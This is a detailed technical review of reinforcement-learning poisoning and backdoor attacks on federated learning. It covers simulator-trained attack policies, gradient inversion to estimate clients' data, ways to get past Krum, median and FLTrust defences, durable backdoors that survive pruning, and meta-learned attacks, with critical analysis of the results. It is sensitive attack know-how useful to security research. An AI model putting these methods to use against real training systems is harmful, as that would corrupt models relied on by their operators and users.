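*Learning to evade* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds an attack on reputation systems in this framework. The attacker does not know how the server evaluates trust. It alternates between sending malicious updates and participating honestly, balancing damage against the risk of detection over the long run. An honest round does no harm by itself but earns trust for later rounds, so a myopic attacker would have no reason to choose one.

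On MNIST, with 20% of clients malicious and the reputation-based defence MAB-RFL in place, the attack kept the model's accuracy down to 26.64%, compared with 92.71% under a static attack and 89.82% under an adaptive one. These results do not show how much of the difference comes from careful timing and how much from simply pausing occasionally.

Liu and colleagues choose actions online with Monte Carlo tree search, which, despite the paper's title, is planning rather than policy learning in the sense of REINFORCE or TD3. At each decision, the search simulates many possible continuations, runs more simulations of the promising ones, and takes the first action of the best one. In its standard form it trains no policy network, but it does need a model to simulate from. The attacker must therefore assume something about how trust responds to good and bad behaviour, and a wrong assumption would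 misdirect the search.

### Learning from live rounds alone

In principle, a group of malicious clients could improve its policy by trial and error during the real training, without first modelling the system. Li, Wu and colleagues considered this for backdoors and judged it unlikely to work, because the attacker gets few opportunities to act and little feedback from each. Li, Sun and Zheng had already reached the same conclusion for untargeted attacks. This approach would not require the attacker to know the honest clients' data, but it needs many samples, and a client can collect one only when the server picks it.

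The shortage is worse when the objective is the final loss, because REINFORCE estimates a gradient by averaging over $K$ complete runs, and each run is then an entire federated training job. A live attacker gets only one job, so $K = 1$. Rewards after each step help, and the standard set-up of Li, Sun and Zheng would provide about 900 of them over 1,000 rounds. But each reward comes from a different stage of training, and an update that does damage in round 50 may fail in round 800. The attacker also has to send bad updates on purpose to learn their effects, and a server that keeps a record of them may penalize the client for the rest of the job.

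Both groups therefore train their policies in a simulator, where they can easily run and repeat rounds. They present their case against live learning as a judgement, not an experimental result, and it is stronger when the attacker has more to learn. It is convincing for a policy that must choose thousands of parameters, or even several interacting settings, from scratch. Live feedback is enough for CHAMP and PoisonedFL, however, because each adjusts the strength of its attack by a rule that its designers wrote beforehand. POLAR is an intermediate case, with a policy that learns during the live rounds but decides only which layers of the model to modify.

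## Training an attack policy in a simulator

An attacker can simulate the server and the honest clients on its own machine. It can then run dozens of complete training jobs, send harmful updates and measure the loss after every round, without any of this reaching the real server. The difficulty is that the simulated clients need training data, and the attacker can only estimate what data the real clients hold. Li, Sun and Zheng worked out this approach in full in 2022.

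Two workshop papers came before it. *Learning to Attack Distributionally Robust Federated Learning* (Shen, Li and Zheng, NeurIPS workshop, 2020) studied one attacker that the server selected in every round, among ten clients with IID data. The attacker reconstructed training data from the global models and trained a policy on them with a forerunner of TD3. The policy chose only the factor by which the attacker scaled a gradient, and the goal was to make the model fragile when the test data shift. In one variant, the attacker did not know the aggregation rule and simulated a plain average, yet it still caused more test errors than IPM under the median and Krum. *Coordinated Attacks Against Federated Learning* (Shen, Li and Zheng, 2021) let ten attackers among 100 clients learn together, each with its own action. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the joint attackers reached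 an error rate of 0.735, compared with 0.416 for attackers that learned separately. But the joint attackers pooled the models they received, so they finished estimating the data in 6 rounds instead of 54 and could attack for 64 of the 100 rounds instead of 16. This difference may account for much of the gap.

The 2022 attack has three overlapping phases, estimating the data, training the policy and applying it, which all take place during the real training. In the standard experiment of 1,000 rounds, the malicious clients send no poisoned updates for the first 100 rounds while their leader reconstructs data, because poisoning earlier would blur the gradients that the reconstruction relies on. Policy training starts in the first round, on the attackers' own data, and continues until round 400. The attack begins at round 100 with the leader's current policy, and the attackers switch to newer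 versions as they become available.

### Estimating the clients' data

A gradient contains information about the examples that produced it. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) recovered images from gradients. They started with random noise, computed its gradient, and adjusted the pixels until that gradient pointed in the same direction as the observed one. They ignored the gradients' lengths, which mostly reflect how far training has progressed. They also penalised total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, because natural images are mostly smooth.

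Li, Sun and Zheng apply this method to $\bar{g}_\tau$, the server's average aggregate between two attack steps, which the attackers compute from two global models. The leader starts with a batch $D$ of 32 random images and labels, and looks for the batch that solves

$$\min_D\; 1 - \cos\left(\nabla F_D(w^{t_\tau}),\, \bar{g}_\tau\right) + \frac{\beta}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \mathrm{TV}(x)$$

Here $F_D$ is the average loss on the batch, TV is total variation and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The match can only be approximate, because the honest clients computed their gradients on models earlier than $w^{t_\tau}$.

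On MNIST this produces recognisable but noisy digits. To clean them, the leader trains a network to remove artificial noise added to the malicious clients' own images. It then runs the reconstructed images through that network and adds the results to the malicious clients' own data. The resulting pool, $\tilde{P}$, stands in for all clients' data. In the MNIST experiments, the malicious clients had 200 images of their own, and the leader reconstructed 1,600 more in 50 batches.

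Reconstructing training data from gradients is harder for a client than for a server. Geiping and colleagues assumed a server that sees each client's update separately, and they could recover several images from a batch of 100. Attacking clients see only aggregates. In the standard set-up, ten clients use 128 examples each, so a plain average mixes 1,280 examples. A coordinate-wise median may not be the gradient of any set of examples. Krum makes reconstruction easier, because attackers whom the server samples in two successive rounds can compute one client's gradient exactly. The attackers also need only a rough idea of the data, while a privacy attacker needs to recover someone's actual images.

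Later research has mostly made gradient inversion look harder. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found that it works only early in training, gets much harder as clients take more local steps, and fails against simple processing of the gradients such as rounding them to a few values. The MNIST experiments avoid most of these obstacles, with a small network, one gradient step per client and reconstruction in the first tenth of training. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested modern image classifiers and object detectors from the server's position. They judged reconstruction by this kind of optimisation improbable in up-to-date configurations, even when the client trains on a single image. (They excluded attackers who already have a generative model of the clients' data.)

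By contrast, *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) recovers examples exactly, using algebra instead of a search. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron in the first layer, dividing that neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the example. Subtracting that example's contribution leaves other neurons with only one remaining example, which can be recovered the same way, and so on through the batch. The method recovered 94–100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images from an honestly trained network. It needs a fully connected first layer, but the MNIST network of Li, Sun and Zheng begins with convolutions. It also needs the gradient of a real batch, which the attackers would get under Krum but not under the median.

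The attack depends less on this phase than its place in the design suggests. On MNIST with moderately non-IID data ($q = 0.3$), Li, Sun and Zheng trained one policy with reconstructed data and another on only the malicious clients' own 200 images. Accuracy stayed below 10% under the first policy and rose to as much as 20% under the second, and both did more damage than any of the older attacks. A further variant with no labelled data of its own also beat the older attacks. It used 200 unlabelled images to train the noise-removing network and relied on reconstruction for everything else.

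The attackers' own data are probably so useful because the 20 malicious clients are spread evenly over the ten groups of clients, so together they hold every class in about the right proportions. Attackers in a single hospital would have a more lopsided sample and would depend more on reconstruction. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Li, Sun and Zheng left out reconstruction, mainly because it took too long on their hardware. They added that the best existing methods either could not accurately reconstruct large batches of such images or had no published code.

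They also tried a server that adds random noise to the models it sends out. The noise somewhat degraded the reconstructed MNIST digits, but the attack still outperformed the other attacks against median aggregation with clipping.

### Running the simulator

The leader can use a pool of data to simulate the whole system. It simulates an honest client by drawing a batch from the pool and computing the gradient. It simulates the server by sampling clients at the real rate, applying the real aggregation rule and taking a step with the real learning rate. The attackers are assumed to know all three. The reward is the change in average loss on the pool.

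Each simulated job lasts 1,000 rounds and starts from the first global model the attackers received. Li, Sun and Zheng trained the policy on 80 such jobs for Krum, and on 40 for the clipped median and FLTrust. The published results are for TD3, which outperformed PPO in most cases.

Every simulated client draws from the same pool, so the simulated clients are IID even when the real ones are not. In that case, real honest updates lie further apart than the simulated ones. The policy is then likely to be overcautious, because filters such as Krum let more through when honest updates are scattered. Li, Sun and Zheng observed that attacks of all kinds were mostly more effective on non-IID data, and gave the same reason.

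Policy training was also unsteady. Longer training usually raised the final loss in the simulated jobs, but with setbacks along the way. Since the attackers always use the latest policy, they sometimes use one that is worse than its predecessor. Li, Sun and Zheng suggest a separate test environment for picking the best version, but did not use one for their main results. (A simulator is equally useful to a defender: in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, Li and colleagues use attacks trained in this way to prepare a defence before the real training starts.)

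### Reducing the action to three numbers

Li, Sun and Zheng compress both the state and the action because the full versions are too large to search unless the network is tiny.

The compressed state consists of the parameters of the network's last hidden layer and the number of malicious clients in the current sample. The last hidden layer was chosen because it passes the most important features on to the output. The simulator still runs the full model, but the policy receives only the compressed state. Two models that differ in their early layers can therefore give the policy the same input yet respond differently to the same update. Strictly, this makes the task partially observable.

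Compressing the action was harder. A policy that altered only the last hidden layer worked against Krum and the plain median, but was less effective once the server also clipped the updates. The solution was to leave the direction of the update to an ordinary local search, and let the policy set the controls of that search. Starting from the current model $w^t$, the attacker takes $E$ steps of gradient ascent on

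$$\mathcal{L}(w) = (1-\lambda)\,\tilde{F}(w) + \lambda\,\cos\left(w^t - w,\; \tilde{g}(w^t)\right)$$

where $\tilde{F}$ is the average loss on the pool and $\tilde{g}$ is the average honest gradient that the pool implies. The search ends at some model $\bar{w}$ (or at the average of several searches), and the attacker sends

$$\gamma\,(w^t - \bar{w})$$

The server subtracts what it receives, so this update pulls the global model towards $\bar{w}$. The policy chooses three numbers:

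- $\gamma$ is the scale of the update.
- $E$ is the number of local search steps.
- $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on looking normal. The cosine term is large when the update points in the same direction as an honest one.

Increasing the number of steps $E$ lengthens the update and also turns it towards the steepest parts of the loss, while $\gamma$ changes only its length. Take a model with two parameters, loss $(w_1^2 + 4w_2^2)/2$ and current values (1, 1). An ascent step of size 0.1 multiplies $w_1$ by 1.1 and $w_2$ by 1.4. After one step, the parameters have moved by 0.1 and 0.4, so the second has moved four times as far as the first. After five steps, they have moved by about 0.61 and 4.38, so the second has moved about seven times as far.

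In the image experiments, the policy controlled only two of the three numbers at a time. Against Krum, the clipped median and the geometric median, Li, Sun and Zheng fixed $\lambda$ at 0, so the policy chose $\gamma$ and $E$, and the search did not explicitly favor updates that look normal. Against FLTrust, which rescales every update to a standard length and so makes $\gamma$ useless, the policy chose $E$ and $\lambda$. In practice, the policy learns how strong to make the attack, given the state of the model and the number of malicious clients in the sample.

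To apply the policy, the sampled attackers first tell each other that the server has picked them, so they know how many of them were picked. In the experiments they all take the same action. As with IPM, sending identical updates helps against Krum, but a server that looks for duplicates would notice them. Occasionally the search diverged and produced undefined values, which any server could easily detect. When this happened, the attackers halved $\gamma$ and took one fewer step.

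### Results on image data

In the standard set-up, 20 of the 100 clients are malicious, and the median is combined with norm clipping at a threshold of 2. Li, Sun and Zheng found this combination to be a stronger defence than the median alone. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes, while the other datasets have ten classes.

| Dataset | Aggregation rule | Accuracy under the learned attack | Accuracy of random guessing |
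|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Krum | about 10% | 10% |
| MNIST | Median with clipping | about 50% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Krum | about 10% | 10% |
| EMNIST | Krum | about 2% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Krum | 9.52% | 10% |

Under Krum, the model was soon no better than random guessing after the attack began at round 100. Whenever Krum picks a malicious update, the attacker determines the whole step. The CIFAR-10 result is notable because the policy trained on only 500 of the malicious clients' own images, although these were a fair sample because the data were IID. Against clipping combined with the median, which limits how much any one round can change the model, the attack only halved the accuracy.

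The attackers needed a sizeable share of the clients for this (eight out of 100 were enough on MNIST, seven were not).

Li, Sun and Zheng compared their learned attack with IPM, LMP and explicit boosting (EB). The learned attack did the most damage under Krum and the clipped median on every dataset, even though IPM and LMP started 100 rounds earlier and, unlike the learned attack, had access to the honest clients' updates.

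Some details of the comparison, however, favoured the learned attack. IPM used a multiple of 5 by default, although it needs a small multiple to get past Krum. When the server clipped updates as well as taking the median, LMP still used its version for the plain median, whereas the learned policy had trained against the clipping in its simulator. Under the geometric median on MNIST, LMP eventually did about as much damage as the learned attack but took longer.

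The most informative comparison is with EB. In the version that Li, Sun and Zheng implemented, each attacker takes five steps of gradient ascent on the malicious clients' data and multiplies the result by 5. This is almost the learned attack with $E$ and $\gamma$ held constant. The learned attack did much better, so the choice of these numbers clearly matters. But it may have done better because the policy adapts them from round to round, or simply because it found better values than 5 and 5. Comparing it with an attack that uses the best constant pair found in the same simulator would separate the two explanations. Without that comparison, the results are strong evidence that the simulator is useful, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is.

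### FLTrust and the server's own data

FLTrust favours updates that agree with $g_0$, which the server computes from its own small, clean dataset, the root data. Li, Sun and Zheng tested the defence on EMNIST with 100 root examples. The attackers had 5,000 images and skipped the reconstruction phase. The outcome depended on whether the attackers knew the root data (or, equivalently, $g_0$ in each round) and whether the root data were a fair sample of the 47 classes.

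| | Fair sample | 30% of root examples from one class |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers know the root data | accuracy falls to about 50% | larger effect |
| Attackers do not know the root data | little effect | substantial but unstable effect |

With access to the root data, the attackers can use a different local search. They climb

$$(1-\lambda)\,\tilde{F}(w) - \lambda\,F_0(w)$$

where $F_0$ is the loss on the root data. The search looks for a model that is bad in general but good on the server's 100 examples. With only about two examples per class, there are plenty of such models. An update towards one of them lowers the loss on the root data, as $g_0$ does, so FLTrust tends to trust it.

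The version of LMP in this comparison also knew the server's root update, as well as the honest clients' updates, but had little effect when the root data were a fair sample. The learned attack had a larger effect when it knew the root update, although its different search objective may explain much of the difference. It also failed when it didn't know the root update. At least in this experiment, a server was safe from the learned attack if it kept its root data private and the data were representative. Li, Sun and Zheng expect biased root data to be common in practice, which would make the right-hand column more relevant.

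The earlier workshop paper reported a much stronger result. With five attackers among 100 clients, Shen and colleagues raised the error under FLTrust on Fashion-MNIST to 0.657, while the older attacks left it below 0.15. That experiment used a sampling rate more favorable to the attackers (20%) and a tenth as many rounds, so the two results do not strictly conflict. Only the later experiment separates the attackers' knowledge of the root data from the quality of that data.

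### A network with 28 parameters

To find out how much the compression weakens the attack, Li, Sun and Zheng built a problem small enough not to need it. Each example is a point in the plane, labelled by whether it lies inside or outside a circle. The network has two hidden layers, of four and two neurons, and 28 parameters. The policy could observe all the parameters and choose every entry of the update. The table gives the model's final accuracy in per cent. For FLTrust, the attackers knew the root data.

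| Attack | Median with clipping | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| IPM | 96.70 | 100 |
| LMP | 89.04 | 100 |
| Learned, two numbers | 88.04 | 100 |
| Learned, all 28 entries | 68.90 | 68.90 |

The compressed policy was barely better than LMP against the median and useless against FLTrust. The full policy reduced accuracy to 68.90% under the median, FLTrust and Krum, even when only 5% of clients were malicious. Li, Sun and Zheng describe this figure as the worst case for the problem. Getting exactly the same figure under all three defenses suggests that the network had collapsed and gave every point the same label.

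This is the paper's clearest sign that reinforcement learning can find attacks that a local search misses. It needed only eight simulated jobs, but it searched a space of only 28 dimensions. Even a small image classifier has thousands of parameters, and all the image results above come from the compressed form.

### What an inaccurate simulator costs in theory

A policy that is optimal in the simulator need not be optimal against the real server. Li, Sun and Zheng bound the difference. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected sum of rewards that policy $\pi$ earns in the real system, $\pi^*$ the policy that is best there, and $\tilde{\pi}$ the policy that is best in the simulator. Theorem 1 states that

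$$|J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde{\pi})| \le 2H\varepsilon\delta\left[(L + L_v)L_z\eta + 2L\right]$$

with the following quantities:

- $H$ is the number of attack steps and $\eta$ the server's learning rate.
- $\varepsilon$ is the share of clients that are honest.
- $\delta$ is an upper limit on the distance between the pool $\tilde{P}$ and any honest client's data. The distance is the 1-Wasserstein distance: the smallest average distance by which examples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
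- $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as the model or the example changes.
- $L_z$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss, taken with respect to the model, can change as the example changes.
- $L_v$ limits how fast the best achievable future reward can change as the current model changes.

The bound combines two errors caused by wrong data. The simulated clients compute wrong gradients, so the simulated model drifts from the real one by at most $\eta L_z \varepsilon\delta$ per round. The wrong data also distort the reward by up to $2L\varepsilon\delta$ per step. The proof sums these errors over $H$ steps and doubles the total because it compares the simulator with reality once for each of the two policies.

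$\delta$ applies to each honest client separately, so if the clients differ, it stays above zero even when the attacker estimates the pooled data perfectly.

Li, Sun and Zheng then simplify the bound. With a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{H}$, they say, the loss of performance is of order

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\,\delta\sqrt{H}$$

This does not follow from the theorem as stated. Expanding the brackets gives a term $4HL\varepsilon\delta$, which does not contain $\eta$ and so grows in proportion to $H$. Going from 100 attack steps to 10,000 would multiply this term by 100, but $\sqrt{H}$ by only 10.

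The linear term turns out to be slack in the proof. The proof counts the error in the reward at every step, but the rewards add up to the final loss minus the initial loss, and the initial loss is the same for both policies. Only the error in the final loss matters. Bounding that directly gives

$$|J(\pi^*) - J(\tilde{\pi})| \le 2L\varepsilon\delta\,(1 + L_z\eta H)$$

provided that the learning rate is small enough for a round of honest training not to push two different models further apart. With $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{H}$, the right-hand side does grow like $\sqrt{H}$.

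The shorter bound also avoids a slip in the estimate of $L_v$. To limit $L_v$, Li, Sun and Zheng work out how much closer together two models get in one round, when both receive the same malicious updates. They arrive at a factor of

$$\varepsilon\,\max(|1-\eta\alpha|,\,|1-\eta\beta|)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are now the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. This multiplies the entire distance between the models by $\varepsilon$, although the server averages only the gradients over clients and keeps the old model whole. The factor should have an additional $1-\varepsilon$. With 80% honest clients and a maximum of 0.99, it is 0.992 instead of 0.792, and over a long attack the limit on $L_v$ rises from about $8.6L$ to about $249L$. The corrected estimate also grows as the learning rate shrinks, which cancels the $\eta$ beside $L_v$ in the theorem and leaves another term proportional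 to $H$.

The theorem describes a system very different from those in the experiments. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, which is not true of neural network losses. It also assumes that every client takes part in every round and trains on one example at a time, and that the server combines their updates by plain averaging. Under plain averaging, a single malicious client that knows the other updates can already produce any aggregate it likes, so a learned policy is least useful to an attacker in this setting.

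It is hard to see how the analysis extends to Krum, although Li, Sun and Zheng write that it extends readily to more general settings. A tiny change in the honest clients' data can make Krum switch from one update to another, and no constant like $\eta L_z$ bounds the resulting jump in the model. The median does not jump this way, but it can take each parameter from a different client, so a round of honest training is no longer guaranteed to bring two models closer together, even when the loss is strongly convex.

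## Simulator-trained policies for backdoors and for several aggregation rules

Li, Sun and Zheng train each policy to lower a model's overall accuracy against a single aggregation rule that the attackers know. Two later attacks also use a simulator. In a 2023 workshop paper, Li, Wu and colleagues train policies that plant backdoors. *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an untargeted attack intended to work against several rules.

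### A reward that counts the clean-up

A server can also defend a model after training. Pruning removes neurons that hardly respond to clean inputs, because these neurons can carry a backdoor. Neuron Clipping limits how strongly any neuron can respond. If an attacker ignores these defences, the server may still remove a backdoor that got past the aggregation rule.

Li, Wu and colleagues therefore compute the reward on the cleaned model. With $h$ for the post-training defence, the mixed reward described earlier becomes

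$$r^t = -\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda F(h(w^{t+1})) + (1-\lambda)F_b(h(w^{t+1}))\right]$$

Training continues from the uncleaned model $w^{t+1}$, so $h$ affects only the score. Suppose one update gives a backdoor loss of 0.05 before pruning and 2.0 after, while another gives 0.3 before and 0.4 after. An attacker who scores the uncleaned model prefers the first update, even though pruning would destroy its backdoor.

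A real server would normally clean the model once, at the end of training. The simulator instead applies $h$ to every intermediate model, because a reward that came only at the end would give the policy little indication of which of several hundred updates had helped. Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these defences can behave erratically until the main task has nearly converged.

The weight $\lambda$ also has to be tuned. They used 0.5 by default, 0.4 for the median and 0.375 for Krum. Setting $\lambda = 0$, which removes the main task from the reward, made the backdoor even stronger under Neuron Clipping, but ordinary accuracy fell sharply. Tuning by hand is slow because each new value requires training a new policy. They suggest instead setting a minimum accuracy on the main task and training the policy to maximise the backdoor within that limit.

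### Two steps and six settings

As in the untargeted attack, the policy chooses the settings of a local procedure, which then computes the individual parameters. In the first step, the attackers train the current global model on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The policy chooses the share of poisoned examples, the batch size, the number of training steps and the learning rate. The training gives an update $\tilde{g}$ that contains the backdoor.

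The second step makes the update less conspicuous. The attackers also compute $g$, the update that honest training on their clean data would have produced. In each layer, they select the fraction $\alpha$ of parameters for which $\tilde{g}$ and $g$ differ most, and change each of these to

$$\tilde{g}_i - \beta(\tilde{g}_i - g_i)$$

The policy chooses $\alpha$, the share of parameters to adjust, and $\beta$, how far to move them toward their honest values. At $\beta = 0$ nothing changes, and at $\beta = 1$ the selected parameters return to their honest values. For example, suppose a layer's malicious update is $\tilde{g} = (0.9, 0.2, -0.5, 0.1)$ and its honest update is $g = (0.1, 0.25, -0.4, 0.1)$. With $\alpha$ at 25% and $\beta = 0.5$, only the first entry changes, from 0.9 to 0.5, and the distance between the two updates falls from 0.81 to 0.42. The disguise probably weakens the backdoor,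 since the parameters that deviate most are likely to be the ones that carry it, so the policy has to balance disguise against backdoor strength.

The first step resembles the attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). The experiments use that attack as a baseline, called BFL, but without the original's boosting. The second step borrows from *Neurotoxin* (2022), an attack that keeps the backdoor out of the parameters that honest clients change most. A person chooses fixed settings for those earlier attacks, whereas the policy can change them every round based on the parameters of the last two hidden layers and the number of malicious clients in the sample.

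Learning all six settings at once proved hard, so Li, Wu and colleagues split them between two policies, one for each step of the attack. They trained the policies in turn with TD3, switching every 10,000 training steps, for 80,000 in total. Under Krum, the resulting attack reached nearly 100% backdoor success. A single policy for all six settings reached only about 80% after the same number of training steps, apparently because it had not converged.

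The simulator is simpler than its predecessor in that the attackers imitate the other clients using only their own examples, without reconstructing anyone's data from gradients. They can therefore train the policy before the real training begins.

### Results with five malicious clients

Five of the 100 clients were malicious, the server sampled ten clients per round, and all clients held IID data. The trigger was meant to make the model classify a 1 as a 7 on MNIST and an aeroplane as a truck on CIFAR-10. The table gives the backdoor success rates.

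| Defence | Learned attack | BFL |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | about 100% within 100 rounds, then stable | fluctuates at a lower level |
| Median | about 100% within 100 rounds, then stable | fluctuates at a lower level |
| Norm bounding | about 100% after 220 rounds | never above 50% |
| Plain average, then Neuron Clipping or Pruning | gets past both | both reduce it |

Main-task accuracy was about the same for both attacks under Krum and the median, but it was higher for the learned attack under norm bounding, which clips large updates.

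These are strong results for so few attackers. With five malicious clients in 100, about 58% of rounds include none, and about four-fifths of the other rounds include exactly one. In most attack rounds, a single malicious update therefore had to succeed on its own, so the attackers could not rely on sending identical updates, which had helped the untargeted attack against Krum. Under the median, one client among ten can move a parameter no further than a neighbouring honest value, so the backdoor must have entered through many small shifts. The untargeted attack had needed more malicious clients, but a backdoor requires a much smaller change in the model's behaviour.

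Because the data were IID, the attackers' 3,000 MNIST images (600 per client) were a fair sample of everyone's data, which made the simulator accurate. But malicious updates also stand out more when data are IID. Li, Wu and colleagues report no experiments with non-IID data, which would be needed to tell which effect is larger.

The PGD baseline, which keeps the malicious model within a fixed distance of the global one, did better than BFL but worse than the learned attack. The DBA baseline did badly throughout, but the test was poorly suited to it. DBA gives each malicious client only one part of the trigger, while the score depends on the whole trigger, and most attack rounds had only one malicious client.

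The norm-bounding result is hard to interpret precisely, because the paper gives the bound as 0.05 in the main text and 0.02 in the appendix. With a tighter bound, each malicious update contributes less and the backdoor takes longer to build up, so the significance of the 220 rounds depends on which bound is correct.

As with the untargeted attack, the experiments do not compare against the best constant settings, so the benefit of changing the settings every round is unknown.

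### How long a backdoor lasts

In cross-device training, a malicious phone may take part only once, so a backdoor is of little use if it disappears soon afterwards. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, a single malicious update immediately raised backdoor success to almost 100%, but success then gradually declined. A backdoor triggered by green cars faded faster than one triggered by striped walls, possibly because green cars look more like the honest clients' data.

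*Neurotoxin* explains the decline with a model in which the backdoor sits in a single parameter. If the main task also uses that parameter, any honest update may push it back, and the chance that the backdoor survives falls with every round. *Chameleon* (2023) measures durability by a backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the last attack for which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold.

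Li, Wu and colleagues let the attackers act only in the first 100 rounds, against plain averaging with no further defence. By round 100, all the attacks worked on about 100% of triggered inputs. At round 300 the learned backdoor still worked on 80%, which gives it a lifespan of about 200 rounds at a threshold of 80%. BFL, Neurotoxin and Anticipate had all fallen below 40% by round 300. Anticipate is an earlier attack that simulates the next few rounds of plain averaging before it chooses an update.

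They attribute this to planning, since the policy simulates the future of the system and optimises a long-term objective. The reward fits that explanation only partly. They set it to zero in every round without a malicious client, so a policy earns nothing for a backdoor that outlives the attackers' participation. It does gain from a backdoor that lasts until the next attack, but attacks here are only about 2.4 rounds apart on average. Surviving 200 rounds of honest training goes far beyond what the reward encouraged. The policy may simply have found settings that produce a more robust backdoor. Training the same attack with a discount factor of zero would show how much the planning contributes.

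Later attacks achieved long lifespans without reinforcement learning. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked between rounds 2,000 and 2,100, and the backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds afterwards, again with no defence. The attack trains the model to give triggered inputs the same internal features as ordinary examples of the target class, so that honest training is less likely to undo the change. The timing may also have helped, because honest updates are usually smaller late in training. The reinforcement-learning backdoor had to survive from round 100, when the model was still changing quickly.

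*Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a test closer to a defended system, with non-IID CIFAR-10 data and the FLAME defence. After the malicious clients left at the end of 400 rounds, backdoor success remained high for the paper's attack but gradually fell for Neurotoxin. The paper's attack optimises the trigger, whereas Li, Wu and colleagues fix it in advance, so their policy cannot gain durability this way.

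### When the attackers guess the defence wrong

The attackers knew the defence in all but one of these simulator experiments. In the exception, Li, Wu and colleagues trained a policy against plain averaging while the real server used norm bounding, and the attack failed. The simulator had not penalised large or unusual updates, so the policy had learned to send them.

The same mistake in the simulator weakened the 2020 attack of Shen, Li and Zheng less, but its attacker took part in every round. A wrong simulator evidently weakens the attack much more when 5% of clients are malicious and they participate sporadically.

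Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that attackers who do not know the defence should prepare for a strict one and then keep updating the policy with feedback from the real training. They leave designing such an attack as an open problem. One could train a single policy on a mixture of simulated servers, but the best settings against Krum may be poor against norm bounding, so the policy would have to compromise. Zhou and colleagues use meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to adapt quickly.

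### Learning to adapt

Meta-reinforcement learning produces a learning procedure that can find a good policy for any of a family of related tasks from little experience, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy for one task. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook. Each kitchen has a different layout, and learning every new one from scratch would be slow and possibly dangerous. A robot that has practised adapting to many kitchens can learn the next one much faster.

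For an attacker, each task is a simulated server with a particular aggregation rule. Meta-training repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a simulated server, for example one that uses Krum.
2. Attack it for a short time and adjust the policy according to the rewards. This is the inner loop.
3. Measure how well the adjusted policy performs.
4. Change the starting policy so that the adjusted policies perform better across all the servers. This is the outer loop.

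A well-known version comes from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the starting policy, and let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be its loss on task $i$, here the negative of its expected return. One step of adaptation with step size $a$ gives

$$\theta'_i = \theta - a\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

The outer loop, with step size $b$, then updates the start:

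$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_i \ell_i(\theta'_i)$$

The outer loop differentiates the loss after adaptation with respect to the parameters before adaptation, so it has to differentiate through the adaptation's gradient steps.

The best starting point can be quite different from the best compromise. Suppose the policy is a single number $\theta$, the strength of the attack. Against the first rule the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 2)^2$, and against the second it is $2(\theta - 6)^2$. A policy that cannot adapt does best at $\theta = 5.2$, close to 6, because the second loss is steeper. If the attacker can take one step with $a = 0.2$, the best start is 2.8. The steeper loss produces a large step against the second rule, from 2.8 to 5.36, so the attacker can start far from 6. The step against the first rule is small, so the start has to be closer to 2.

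| Start | After one step, rule 1 | After one step, rule 2 | Sum of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 4.56 | 5.84 | 3.33 |
| 2.8 | 2.64 | 5.36 | 1.02 |

Beck and colleagues name two costs. Meta-training needs much more data than ordinary training, and the learned procedure may work poorly on tasks unlike those it trained on. The first is bearable for an attacker with a fast simulator. The second matters more, since a server may use a rule that no simulated server had. (In their defence, Li, Li and colleagues apply meta-learning on the server's side.)

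A live attacker also has less room to adapt than these methods usually allow. "Fast" adaptation often means adapting within a handful of episodes, but a whole training job is only one episode. The attacker would have to adapt from individual rounds of that job, and any damage it failed to do while experimenting would count against it. Beck and colleagues distinguish this case from one with a free period of exploration, where an agent can take more risks because the early episodes do not count. They note that the two cases lead to different strategies.

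### One attack for several rules

Zhou and colleagues apply meta-reinforcement learning to an attack that, unlike the earlier ones, also estimates the clients' data with a generative model and treats each layer of the network separately.

The attackers use a conditional generative adversarial network to infer the data from the global gradient. Such a network generally has a generator, which turns random noise and a chosen label into an artificial example, and a discriminator, which classifies examples as real or artificial. The two train against each other until the artificial examples look realistic. Li, Sun and Zheng had to search for pixels anew for each batch of 32 images, whereas a trained generator can supply any number of examples from any class. The generator still depends on the information in the global gradient, so a median aggregate remains an obstacle.

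For each layer $l$, the policy chooses a scaling coefficient $s_l$ and a noise value. If $g_l$ is the gradient of that layer and $n_l$ the noise, the malicious update has the form

$$\tilde{g}_l = s_l\,g_l + n_l$$

With one coefficient and one noise value per layer, a network with 18 layers needs 36 numbers, compared with six in the backdoor attack.

Separate coefficients for each layer help the attacker because Krum and similar rules measure the distance between whole updates. Suppose one layer's gradient has length 3 and another's has length 0.3. Setting $s_l = -2$ reverses and doubles a layer's gradient, which adds 81 to the squared distance from the original update in the first layer but only 0.81 in the second. If the second layer matters a lot for accuracy, the attacker can do serious damage there while keeping the whole update close to the original. A single coefficient for the whole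 update would not allow this. The noise can also make the malicious clients' updates differ from one another.

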